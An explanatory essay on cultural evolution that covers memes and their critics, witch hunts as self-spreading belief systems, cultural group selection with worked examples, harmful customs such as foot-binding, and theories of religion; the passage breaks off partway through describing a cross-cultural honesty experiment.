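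Dawkins coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. He argued that memes, like genes, are *replicators*, meaning that their copies are copied in turn, with occasional errors, and some versions leave more copies than others. People have limited time and attention, so a version that spreads usually displaces others. It may spread because it is useful, but also because it is catchy or frightening. Quillette's *Why Mind Viruses Are Real* (2024) traces the comparison between ideas and infections back to the sociologists Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon in the late nineteenth century. Dawkins added natural selection, which could make ideas better at spreading without anyone intending it.

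One of Dawkins's examples is a harmless change to a song. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the extra words spread because *s* and *k* are easy to hear. If one singer in twenty adds them, a child learning the song by ear will notice them and sing them the next time. The words spread even though the child doesn't prefer them and nobody gains anything by singing them.

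Dawkins called memes selfish only in the sense that selection makes them look as if they were trying to spread. He was also more cautious about culture than many of his followers. He explained in notes to the 1989 edition that he had mainly wanted to show that genes were not the only possible replicators. He was not sure that human culture met the conditions for Darwinian evolution.

In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) wrote that a parasitic replicator needs machinery that copies information accurately and tends to obey the instructions in it. Cells do both for viruses, and computers do both for malicious programs. Brains do both less reliably. Dawkins guessed that they copy about as faithfully as an RNA virus, and pointed to accents stable enough for a New Yorker to tell the Bronx from Brooklyn. People obey only some instructions, but often enough for a yo-yo craze to spread through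 a school. He thought children were especially exposed because they have to absorb so much useful information so fast that they can't easily keep the rest out.

Later writers disagreed about how much of culture the theory covers. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), the psychologist Susan Blackmore applies it to all of culture. She describes people as machines for copying memes, and treats usefulness to people as just one of the ways memes survive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people had domesticated many memes, much as farmers domesticated animals. In a summary of his account by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in the blog post *Panmemetics?* (2019), memes first evolved blindly and people then became more reflective about them. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett says that physicists use E=mc² because it is good physics, but that this doesn't explain why people print it on T-shirts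 and ignore Newton's F=ma. Dennett's version of the theory adds little to the explanation of bows and kayaks, which people improve on purpose.

### When a costly idea can spread

Some simple arithmetic shows when an idea can spread despite lowering its carriers' genetic fitness. Take a population of steady size, in which the average person leaves one child to replace them. Carriers of the idea leave only 1 − *s* children each, where *s* is the cost of holding it. A share *t* of those children keep the idea, and each carrier converts *r* outsiders per generation. For every carrier in this generation, the next one will then contain

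t(1 − s) + r

carriers. The idea spreads if this number is greater than 1.

Suppose carriers have a fifth fewer children because of the idea, so *s* is 0.2, and nine in ten of the children they do have keep it. The first term is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so *r* has to exceed 0.28. That is only about two converts for every seven carriers over a lifetime. Even a harmless idea would need an *r* above 0.1 to make up for the children who abandon it, so having fewer children accounts for only 0.18 of the 0.28.

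Dawkins used celibacy as an extreme example. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but he suggested that the idea of celibacy could spread if marriage took up time a priest could otherwise spend influencing his flock. With full celibacy, *s* is 1 and the first term disappears, so each celibate has to recruit more than one successor for the idea to spread. If a married priest would have had one child, with a nine-in-ten chance of following him, celibacy does better than marriage only if it brings in more than 0.9 extra converts.

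If people learn only from their parents, *r* is zero, and the idea can't spread unless its carriers have more children than other people. By contrast, the most harmful memes can be those that travel long distances through the press and television, according to Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology.

The formula applies to an idea that is still rare. As the idea spreads, fewer outsiders remain to convert, and *r* falls. Harm can also reduce *r* directly, since carriers who die stop recruiting. But *s* measures only how much an idea reduces the number of children its carriers have. If an idea makes its carriers miserable without shrinking their families, *s* is zero, and in the example above the idea needs the same 0.1 converts as a harmless one.

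### Do people copy ideas, or rebuild them?

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that culture doesn't replicate. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he argues that listeners get a few clues and work out the rest from what they already know, so communication doesn't copy ideas from one mind to another as a photocopier would.

Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that two items can be very similar, and one can have caused the other, without any copying. For example, one person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in someone else, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber also proposed a thought experiment in which people pass a drawing along a chain. A meaningless scribble changes a little at each step until it is unrecognisable, but a five-pointed star survives even if people are bad at copying lines, because each person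 recognises it as a star and draws a proper one, correcting the previous person's errors.

The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips turned this into a real experiment and concluded that ordinary cultural transmission is reconstruction. He notes that most researchers in cultural evolution accept the point but leave it out of their models, while Sperber's school thinks it is the main thing a causal explanation must include.

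Sperber's objection weakens the analogy with genes but doesn't affect the spread condition, which only counts carriers. It doesn't matter whether a convert copied the idea or rebuilt it, as long as the result has similar effects. The objection is more serious for the claim that selection gradually makes ideas better at spreading. For that to happen, a small change that helps an idea spread has to survive many retellings, and listeners who alter every story to fit what they expect will often erase it.

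Critics also complain that memes have no clear units. Dawkins himself asked whether a symphony is one meme, or whether each movement, phrase or chord is. He answered that any part distinctive enough for people to copy separately can count as a meme. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that thought isn't made of separate units and that dividing it up doesn't help anyone. Blackmore replies that a meme is simply whatever people copy, even if its boundaries are unclear. This makes memes exist by definition, and Blackmore accepts that the real question is whether the concept is useful.

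*The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021) reports that memes have largely disappeared from mainstream social and cognitive science, though Dennett is a significant exception. In *The Case for Memetics*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams partly defends the theory but worries that it is close to true by definition, since any idea that survives must have had something that helped it survive. He guesses that about 95% of research on cultural evolution can do without memetics, because what helps an idea spread usually helps people too. A colleague of his viewed the theory more favorably, saying that researchers who study "cultural variants" have been doing "stealth memetics" all along.

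### Millikan's challenge

The philosopher Ruth Millikan questioned whether it is useful to say that ideas spread for their own benefit. Natural selection gave people ways of learning and wanting things, and people use and pass on ideas to get what they want. These abilities sometimes misfire, but in a passage that Dennett quotes, Millikan saw no reason to think that the misfires regularly give memes purposes different from those of people or their genes. A doughnut recipe spreads because people like fat and sugar, and saying that it also spreads for its own benefit explains nothing more.

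Dennett answers Millikan with the example of a parasite, the lancet fluke. An infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it, and the fluke can then reproduce inside the animal. Selection among flukes produced this behavior, though someone who studied only ants would call it a malfunction. Dennett says that if a fluke can evolve such a trick without a mind, a meme can too. The example shows that Millikan may be wrong in principle, but it doesn't identify an actual idea that has evolved this way.

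In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis (2018) begin by narrowing the claim that ideas spread for their own sake. They reject what they call panmemetics, the view that human culture consists only of selfish memes. They also don't call an idea a parasite just because it is biologically maladaptive. The norm of small families, for example, lowers genetic fitness, but many people adopt it knowingly and are glad they did.

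They reserve the term for certain *systems of misbelief*, sets of false beliefs that cultural evolution has shaped to spread and that work against the interests of the people who hold them. Falsehood matters here because people who act on false beliefs can fail to achieve what they intend. *The scam of pseudoscience* gives the example of someone who gives up medical treatment for cancer. The patient presumably wants to live and is acting on that wish, so human purposes alone don't explain why the belief takes the form it does.

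In a 2017 draft, Boudry and Hofhuis suggested that treating such systems as selfish agents was the only way to understand them properly. In the published version, they say that it can be fruitful, which is easier to defend. The narrow definition also guards against a common abuse. Calling other people's beliefs a virus can be a lazy way to discredit them, as Quillette acknowledges, and critics fear that it leads to demonising the believers.

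### The witch persecutions as a test case

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans put tens of thousands of people to death for witchcraft. Fear of harmful magic was much older, but in the fifteenth century a new set of beliefs, which historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft, appeared in the western Alps. It held that witches made a pact with the Devil, flew at night to gatherings called sabbats, and plotted there against their neighbours. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* that several of these beliefs made accusations multiply.

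| Belief or practice | Effect on accusations |
|---|---|
| Witches cause hail, illness and the death of livestock | Ordinary misfortune could start a case |
| Witches meet at sabbats | Anyone who confessed must have seen others and could name them |
| Witches fly | The others could live in distant towns |
| Witchcraft is an exceptional crime | Courts dropped the usual limits on torture, which produced confessions and names |
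| Children are credible witnesses | More people could accuse |

The number of names each suspect gave matters in the same way as *r* does in the spread condition. In earlier trials, inquisitors had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect. Around Trier, in western Germany, one suspect named 60. Suppose that one in twenty of the people named ended up confessing. With 20 names, each confession leads to one more, so the hunt continues without growing. With 60, each leads to three, and a hunt that starts from one confession produces 81 in the fourth round. Real hunts grew more slowly because suspects often named the same people.

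The Trier hunt reached its height around 1590, after years of terrible weather. Trials began in the countryside, and then a boy described the people he claimed to have seen at a sabbat. In the panic that followed, courts lowered their standards of proof and burned hundreds of people. One of them was Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

The hunt did Trier great harm, but it made the beliefs behind it famous. News sheets, sermons and a new manual by a local bishop carried them across Germany, and large hunts later followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg. A hunt at Wiesensteig in 1562, which killed 62 people after reports of dozens of witches at a sabbat, also encouraged large hunts elsewhere. In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who imagined the sabbat at all pictured a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and trials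 rarely led to more than a few executions.

Hofhuis and Boudry propose that beliefs about witches went through a selection process. The beliefs varied from place to place. Some versions happened to produce big hunts, and people elsewhere heard most about those versions and adopted them. After several rounds, the surviving concept was very good at producing hunts, though nobody had designed it for that. *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting* (Hofhuis 2024) extends the argument to book length.

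Some people did try to spread witch-hunting on purpose. The best known is the friar Heinrich Kramer, who published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487. But Kramer mentions the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in persecutions followed his book. Hofhuis and Boudry suspect he didn't realise how useful the sabbat would be to his cause. Others have suggested that the book's scholastic format left no room for it, or that Kramer disliked the idea because sabbats included men and he wanted to blame women.

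### Did anyone gain?

If some group profited from the witch hunts, we could explain them without treating the belief in witches as a parasite. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system looked too well designed to be an accident, and concluded that the rich had used witches to redirect the anger of the poor. Other scholars have proposed that the beneficiaries were the clergy, city elites, men in general, or officials who wanted the victims' property.

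Hofhuis and Boudry reply that most specialists have abandoned these theories. In the surviving documents, people are genuinely afraid and nobody discusses a hidden plan. Trials were expensive, and the property of the condemned rarely reached the persecutors. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations. Another theory held that hunts relieved tension in the community, but a large hunt created far more tension than it relieved. Some individuals gained, for example by settling a family feud, but this doesn't explain persecution on such a scale.

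The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ propose a stronger candidate, the rival churches. They argue that Catholics and Protestants competed for followers and used the trials to advertise their power to protect people from the Devil. Hofhuis and Boudry's account of Trier contains a partial answer, since Protestants used the hunt there to discredit the Catholic city. Their observation that Catholics often hunted Catholics doesn't count against Leeson and Russ, because a church can show its zeal by burning its own members. Both accounts could be right, since religious rivalry could explain where hunts began and belief in the sabbat could explain how large they grew.

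Many historians distrust any single explanation. Robin Briggs wants a more detailed picture of particular places, but he also thinks fear of witchcraft is an inherited part of human nature. Spiral Nature's *The Witch*, a review of a history by Ronald Hutton, quotes Briggs calling it "a psychic potential". This supports Sperber, since it means people were ready to rebuild the idea of the witch from very few clues. But it can't explain why hunts were so much larger in Franconia than in Holland, where people presumably had the same nature. Brian Levack puts more weight on the courts. Hunts tended to be worst where local judges worked without supervision, while the Parlement of Paris, which heard appeals, upheld only a minority of the death sentences it reviewed. So beliefs about sabbats were not enough by themselves to produce a massacre.

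Midgley used the witch-hunts as an argument against memes, because she thought that only human fears and intentions could explain the hunts. One can tell the whole story in those terms. People were frightened of hunger and hail, believed what they heard from Trier, and copied methods that seemed to have exposed a conspiracy. Hofhuis and Boudry accept all of this, but add that these motives don't explain why the parts of the concept worked together so well, given that nobody chose them for that purpose. This is a reasonable but modest answer to Millikan. Saying that the beliefs benefited is shorthand for a feedback loop that a historian could describe without the word "meme", in which certain beliefs made hunts bigger and the bigger hunts made those beliefs better known.

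One reader of Stewart-Williams asked what observation could prove the memetic theory wrong. The loop does predict that beliefs that enlarged witch hunts should have spread further than beliefs that didn't. A survey of many towns could test this. If belief in large sabbats had spread equally well from places with small hunts, that would count against the theory. Hofhuis and Boudry argue from selected cases, which can't rule out that possibility.

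The case also shows that an idea's harm may do little to slow its spread. Blackmore puts the number of executions at forty to fifty thousand over roughly three centuries. Europe had about 80 million people in 1600, most of whom believed in harmful magic of some kind. In any generation, then, the hunts killed far fewer than one believer in a thousand, and the *s* of the spread condition was close to zero. Too few believers died for their deaths to have ended the persecutions. The persecutions became milder from the 1630s, after the largest hunts had provoked resistance and sharper criticism of how courts ran the trials.

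## The view that culture serves groups at individuals' expense

Some norms harm the people who follow them but help their group. Among the Turkana, who herd cattle in northern Kenya, a man who shows cowardice on a raid can expect his age-mates to beat and fine him. Raids kill many Turkana men, so the norm of bravery is hard to explain by its benefit to each man and easier to explain by the cattle and pasture the Turkana gain as a group.

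Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, trace this idea to Charles Darwin. He thought high moral standards gave a person little or no advantage over his neighbours, but gave a tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Most biologists came to doubt that genes spread this way, because migrants and captives soon mix the genes of neighbouring groups. Richerson and colleagues argue that this process works much better for culture, since newcomers often adopt the customs of the group they join. When norms spread because the groups that hold them do better than other groups, the process is called *cultural group selection*.

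A norm can spread in several ways. A group that holds it may conquer and absorb its neighbours, or grow faster than other groups, as the old-order Anabaptists have. People may also leave badly run groups for better ones, or stay where they are and copy a successful group, as British and American companies copied the research laboratories of the German dye industry.

The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that copying and migration are decisions by individuals, and that neither has to involve selection in the biological sense. This matters for whether culture serves people, because a practice that spreads when people move towards it probably suits most of them, at least in their own judgment, while one that spreads by conquest can do so without anyone's approval.

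### How a costly norm can gain ground

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates what happens inside groups from what happens between them. In a simple example with two groups of 100 people, 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second carry a norm of helping the group. A person's fitness is the number of people who succeed them in the next generation. It equals 1, plus 0.5 times the share of carriers in their group, minus 0.1 if they are a carrier themselves. Successors carry the norm only if the person they succeed did.

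In both groups, carriers have lower fitness than the other members (1.3 versus 1.4 in the first group, and 1.0 versus 1.1 in the second).

| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Carriers after | 104 of 132 | 20 of 108 | 124 of 240 |
| Share after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of carriers falls in each group but rises overall from 50% to nearly 52%, because the group with more carriers grows faster. Price's equation puts this as

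change in overall share = [Cov(W, p) + E(W × Δp)] ÷ W̄

where p is a group's share of carriers, W its average fitness, Δp the change in its share, and W̄ the average fitness of everybody. The covariance, Cov(W, p), measures how far groups with more carriers also grow faster. The other term averages the changes inside groups, giving more weight to groups that grow. In the example, the difference in growth adds 3 percentage points and the losses inside the groups take away about 1.3.

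The gain is temporary if the groups stay as they are, because carriers of the norm keep shrinking as a share of both groups, and eventually their overall share has to fall too. For the norm to keep spreading, something must keep the groups different from each other.

Researchers measure this difference with a statistic called F_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of people and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. When costs and benefits simply add up, as they do here, a norm that helps the group gains ground if

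F_ST > cost to the carrier ÷ benefit to the group

The example has an F_ST of 0.36, above the required 0.2 (0.1 ÷ 0.5). If the groups had started with 60 and 40 carriers, F_ST would have been only 0.04, and carriers' overall share would have fallen to about 48%.

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries using answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and attitudes. Average F_ST was about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. So a cultural norm could spread if it helped the group more than about 12 times as much as it harmed the carrier, whereas a gene would have to help the group about 200 times as much. This makes selection between groups far more plausible for culture than for genes, though a ratio of 12 to 1 is still hard to meet.

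### Clans that disappear in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups die out. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea puzzle* that they found 18% of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across several peoples the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A clan usually ended when it lost a war and its members scattered to relatives elsewhere. Soltis and colleagues calculated that at such rates a norm that helped groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. This is much too slow to explain customs that change within a lifetime.

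The refugees may have taken up their hosts' customs, so their survival needn't have stopped the winners' norms from spreading. But Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little about the winners' customs. Clans disappeared often enough for selection to work, but that doesn't show that better norms replaced worse ones.

Turchin regards war as the main force behind the rise of large states, but he thinks war in New Guinea did nothing to produce larger or more cooperative societies, even though by one estimate it killed 35% of Mae Enga men. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so whole cultures have rarely displaced one another. The wars were mostly between clans of the same people, who already shared a culture.

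The Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, provide a better case, because the anthropologist Raymond Kelly identified a custom that helped the Nuer expand. The Nuer's rules about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives the bride's, led them to maintain larger tribes, which could field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many of the Dinka they defeated. The custom served the Nuer as a group but harmed the people who lost their land.

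### Whom Kenyan herders help

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a more specific prediction. If competition between groups shapes norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups. The researchers studied the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four peoples who compete for water and grazing in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 norms about matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. Nearly all the participants also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the main character's clan, another clan or another people.

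F_ST was at most 0.058 between clans, or between territorial sections of the Turkana, but ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples. An increase from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a person would endorse helping. Geographic distance made no significant difference in the same analysis. The best predictor of unwillingness to help was a difference in norms about raiding.

Culture and distance are hard to separate here, since the two had a correlation of 0.93. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms followed distance less closely, with a correlation of 0.63, and still predicted cooperation best. The Rendille were an exception, as they were more willing to help a Samburu than a Rendille from another clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. They are few and militarily weak, and rely on the friendship of the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that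 Rendille elders may have worked out this norm by discussion, in which case it came more from diplomacy than from selection.

The study also recorded what people said was right at a single point in time, and did not track any norm as it spread. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* requires evidence that groups differ and that some practices spread between groups more than others. The Kenyan results are strong evidence that groups differ, but the spread is an inference.

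Even if the inference is right, the raiding norms may not do anyone much good. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. But selection between groups favors groups that do better than their rivals, even if they do badly in absolute terms. A warlike norm can spread until every group has it, and then more young men die in all of them and no group has an advantage.

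Competition between groups doesn't have to produce hostility. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, show that the simple F_ST condition holds only when costs and benefits add up in a fixed way. When the best choice depends on what others are doing, as it often does, greater cultural distance can make it harder for a helpful norm to spread. Beheim and Bell suggest that groups that mainly trade, or help each other through local disasters, might instead develop norms of generosity towards outsiders.

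### Pinker's objections, and the case from self-interest

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He regards cultural group selection as a loose metaphor that adds nothing to ordinary history. People evolved in small groups where they would meet again, so they are generous partly to protect their reputations, and in a modern city the same instincts make them generous even to strangers they will never see again. He also doubts that group competition would make people willing to sacrifice themselves, because they would gain more by getting others to do it. Armies have relied heavily on coercion and indoctrination.

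Henrich replied that misfiring instincts don't explain how fairness varies across societies. He and his colleagues had people in many societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. People from larger societies with more trade were fairer and more willing to punish low offers. In some of the smallest societies, people didn't punish low offers at all. If fairness were left over from life in small groups, people who still live in small groups should show at least as much of it as anyone.

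Henrich also argues that reputation can't replace group selection as an explanation, because it can support almost any behaviour. Leaving no tip looks mean in America, while leaving one looks odd in Japan. Reputation explains why people follow the local rule but not why a place has that rule. Henrich has less of an answer on coercion, because he says deception and manipulation are limited by people learning to avoid manipulators or leaving the group, and a conscript or a slave can't do either.

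*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises a different objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He argues that people learn from many sources and check what they learn against experience, so a cultural variant has no clear parent and selection has no lineage to act on. This is close to Sperber's objection to memes. Henrich gives the usual reply that selection doesn't require exact copies. Half of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book on cultural evolution deal with continuously varying traits that people copy with any amount of error.

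The most serious rival explanation is self-interest. Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (2017) that people push for rules that benefit themselves, and that which rules result depends on who can enforce what. The rules favour the strong when power is unequal, but when power is fairly equal they can look designed for the group. For example, a rule against theft suits nearly everyone, because everyone wants other people not to steal.

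Handley and Mathew think this can't easily explain the Kenyan norms. Turkana norms deter raids on nearly a million other Turkana but encourage raids on neighbouring peoples, even though peace with the neighbours would save many lives. But some individuals do benefit from raiding. Glowacki and Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, herders who live near the Turkana, men who had taken part in more small raids had more wives and children. That result may overstate the rewards, because the study could not include men who had died young on raids. Still, the norm could persist because it benefits enough influential men, whether or not it benefits the group.

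### Punishment can sustain almost anything

In the example with two groups, carriers always did worse than their neighbours. Boyd and Richerson showed how punishment can reverse this in their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Suppose that following a custom leaves each member of a group of 50 people worse off by 10 units a year, and that every enforcer takes 1 unit from anyone who breaks it. If all 49 other members enforce the custom, someone who breaks it gains 10 units and loses 49. Members are better off obeying as long as more than ten people enforce the rule. Enforcing it also takes effort, so people might be tempted to leave that to others. In Boyd and Richerson's solution, enforcers also punish those who fail to punish. Once nearly everyone obeys, hardly anyone needs punishing, so enforcement takes little effort.

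This calculation does not depend on whether the custom benefits the group. Digging irrigation ditches and cutting off a finger joint would be equally stable customs. In a public-goods experiment in 16 cities, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) let participants pay to punish each other. In some cities, participants mainly punished those who contributed too little, and cooperation rose. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed generously, and cooperation stayed low.

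If punishment makes a helpful norm stable, people who follow it no longer lose out within their own group, and cultural group selection can spread the norm even if it gives the group only a small advantage over others. But punishment makes harmful norms just as stable, and a better-run group may take centuries to replace one that is stuck with them.

### Foot-binding and genital cutting

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, bending the toes under and eventually breaking the arch. Female genital cutting, which can cause bleeding, infection and dangerous births, is still common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it. Both customs cause severe harm, and loving parents have arranged them.

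The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) proposed that footbinding and infibulation are both conventions about marriage. On his account, they began in very unequal societies to assure powerful men of their wives' fidelity, and other families took them up to improve their daughters' prospects. Once every family with a son expected a bride with bound feet, a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried, even though all the families might have preferred a world without the custom. Nobody had to organise this penalty, because it came from possible husbands rejecting her.

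Mackie's account predicts that such a custom can collapse quickly if enough families stop together. Chinese reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Campaigners against genital cutting in Senegal later used public pledges in a similar way.

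Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested the convention account in 45 communities in Sudan. Families there paint a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, often just before she starts school. Because people may lie about cutting, the researchers counted the new pupils with hennaed feet. If families were simply coordinating with each other, nearly all the girls in a community should be cut, or nearly none. Instead, rates varied smoothly from low to high across communities, and families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who didn't.

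This is strong evidence against a sharp tipping point in those communities, and campaigners may be wrong to expect that a pledge by some families will lead the rest to stop. Neighbours could still influence each other, since the threshold would be blurred if families differ in how much they care about a daughter's marriage prospects or look for husbands in different places. Using surveys from five West African countries, Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson (2017) found that a girl was more likely to be cut if cutting was common in her ethnic group. In groups where it was common, women who had been cut also had more surviving children than women who hadn't. So being cut can raise a woman's genetic fitness when cutting is common around her, even though it damages her health.

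Mackie's explanation of foot-binding also has a rival. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly rural women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it declined because factory-made thread and cloth destroyed the value of their work. If they are right, the custom served parents at their daughters' expense. The theory of self-interest would predict this, since young girls had no power to enforce anything.

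Neither account includes any benefit of foot-binding to the group as a whole. Nobody has shown that villages that bound feet outgrew or outfought those that didn't, and laming half the population is unlikely to have helped. If cultural group selection was acting against the custom, it failed to remove it in a thousand years, whereas persuasion, government bans and cheap cloth did so in a few decades.

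### Serving the group or serving its rulers

Scholars can easily mistake a benefit to rulers for a benefit to the group, because a society whose rulers are secure looks stable from outside. Joseph Watts and colleagues (2016) studied the effects of human sacrifice in 93 traditional Austronesian societies across the Pacific, Southeast Asia and Madagascar. Occasions for sacrifice included the death of a chief, the breaking of a taboo and the launch of a new boat. Chiefs and priests usually ordered the killing, and the victims were usually of low status, such as slaves.

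| Inherited differences in rank | Societies with human sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Some, but people could change rank | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| Strict, with little chance to change rank | 18 of 27 (67%) |

This pattern could mean that sacrifice strengthened inherited ranks or that strong chiefs had the power to sacrifice people. To find out which, Watts and colleagues used a family tree of Austronesian languages to estimate the order in which the societies gained and lost each feature. In the best-supported histories, human sacrifice made societies with inherited ranks less likely to lose them and more likely to develop strict hereditary classes. The researchers conclude that rulers used ritual killing to frighten people and to present their own power as the will of the gods.

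The method infers history from descriptions of societies at one period, and many of these came from missionaries, who had reasons to dwell on human sacrifice. But the statistical link between sacrifice and rank is clear, and it fits what is known about who ordered the killings and who died. The study measured whether ranks lasted, not whether societies that practised sacrifice grew faster, won more wars or fed their people better. It is therefore evidence that sacrifice served chiefs, but it does not show whether sacrifice also benefited the groups they ruled.

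## Are religions adaptations, by-products or parasites?

Religions include prayers, food rules and monasteries, as well as rituals that helped chiefs stay in power. Researchers have explained religions in three main ways, which lead to different predictions.

Religion may be a *by-product* of mental habits that evolved for something else, just as blood is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, though the colour does nothing. If so, religious ideas should be alike around the world and fit the way people already think, but believers need not be better off than anyone else. If religion is an *adaptation*, believers, their families or their groups should do better than similar people without it, and the benefits of its demanding practices should make up for the burdens. If it is a *parasite*, it should have features that attract and keep believers even when it harms them, without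 enough benefit to relatives or the group to make up for the harm.

A religious belief can fit more than one of these descriptions. It could begin as a by-product and later spread because it helped groups, or because it exploited the people who held it.

### Gods that come easily to mind

Pascal Boyer, Scott Atran and Justin Barrett developed the by-product account around 2000. Part of it concerns *agency detection*, the ability to notice that something nearby has a mind. Mistaking a leopard for the wind is far more dangerous than mistaking the wind for a leopard. Barrett argued that evolution therefore made people too ready to detect agents, and that the false alarms make spirits seem plausible.

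Direct tests have given this idea little support. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk (2019) put people in threatening situations, where false alarms should be most common, and did not find that threat made them detect more agents. Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan (2013) found that North Americans who readily saw human traits in animals and objects were no more likely to believe in God. Belief was more closely related to thinking of minds as separate from bodies and to seeing purpose in natural events.

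The other part of the account is Boyer's proposal that people remember an idea best if it is *minimally counterintuitive*, meaning that it breaks one or two expectations about a kind of thing and keeps the rest. A ghost walks through walls but has an ordinary mind, so listeners can work out that it will resent an insult. A ghost that also existed only on Tuesdays and remembered the future would be much harder to keep track of.

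Barrett and Melanie Nyhof (2001) had people read and retell stories, and found that they remembered counterintuitive items better than ordinary or merely odd ones. Boyer and Charles Ramble found similar results in France, Gabon and Nepal. But when Lauren Gonce and colleagues (2006) presented the items without a story, people recalled the ordinary ones better. Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006) compared whole lists, and found that people forgot least over a week when a list was mostly ordinary with a few counterintuitive items. The memory advantage therefore depends on the context and the delay, and does not hold generally for single ideas.

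Remembering an idea is also different from believing it. People remember Mickey Mouse, a talking animal, but don't worship him. Czechs and Slovaks shared a state for most of the twentieth century and presumably have the same mental habits, yet Slovaks are much more religious. Willard and Lubomír Cingl (2017) found that such habits could not explain the difference. Growing up around adults who visibly practised their religion was a better predictor.

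### Communes that asked a lot

Religious demands for sacrifice are hard to explain as a by-product. On the adaptation account, they can keep out freeloaders, because someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up alcohol, private property and sex to get them.

Richard Sosis tested this on communes in the nineteenth-century United States. In his sample of 200, 39% of the religious communes but only 6% of the secular ones were still running after twenty years. Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) then looked at 83 communes with good enough records to count their demands, such as bans on certain foods, rules about clothing and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. The religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

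The secular result is a problem for the theory, since giving up alcohol should deter freeloaders whatever the reason for the rule. Sosis suggested that religious rules hold up better because they rest on claims nobody can check, whereas members of a secular commune can decide that a rule isn't worth the trouble. The causation could also run the other way, with communes adding rules as they aged. And a commune can last a long time without being good for its members. The Shakers banned sex and have survived since the eighteenth century by taking in converts and orphans, though only a handful remain.

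### Do watchful gods make people fairer?

Norenzayan and colleagues combine the by-product and adaptation accounts. They accept that belief in gods began as a by-product, but argue that some groups came to believe in powerful gods who watch people and punish them for wronging each other. Such beliefs would make strangers more trustworthy, so these groups could grow larger and outcompete others.

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues tested the psychological part in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019). They recruited 2,228 people, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to Hindus in Mauritius. In one game, each participant sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. For each coin, they silently chose a cup and rolled the die. If it landed on one colour, the coin went into the chosen cup, and if it landed on the other, the coin went into the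 other cup. Nobody could catch a cheat, but honest players would put about half the coins in each cup on average.

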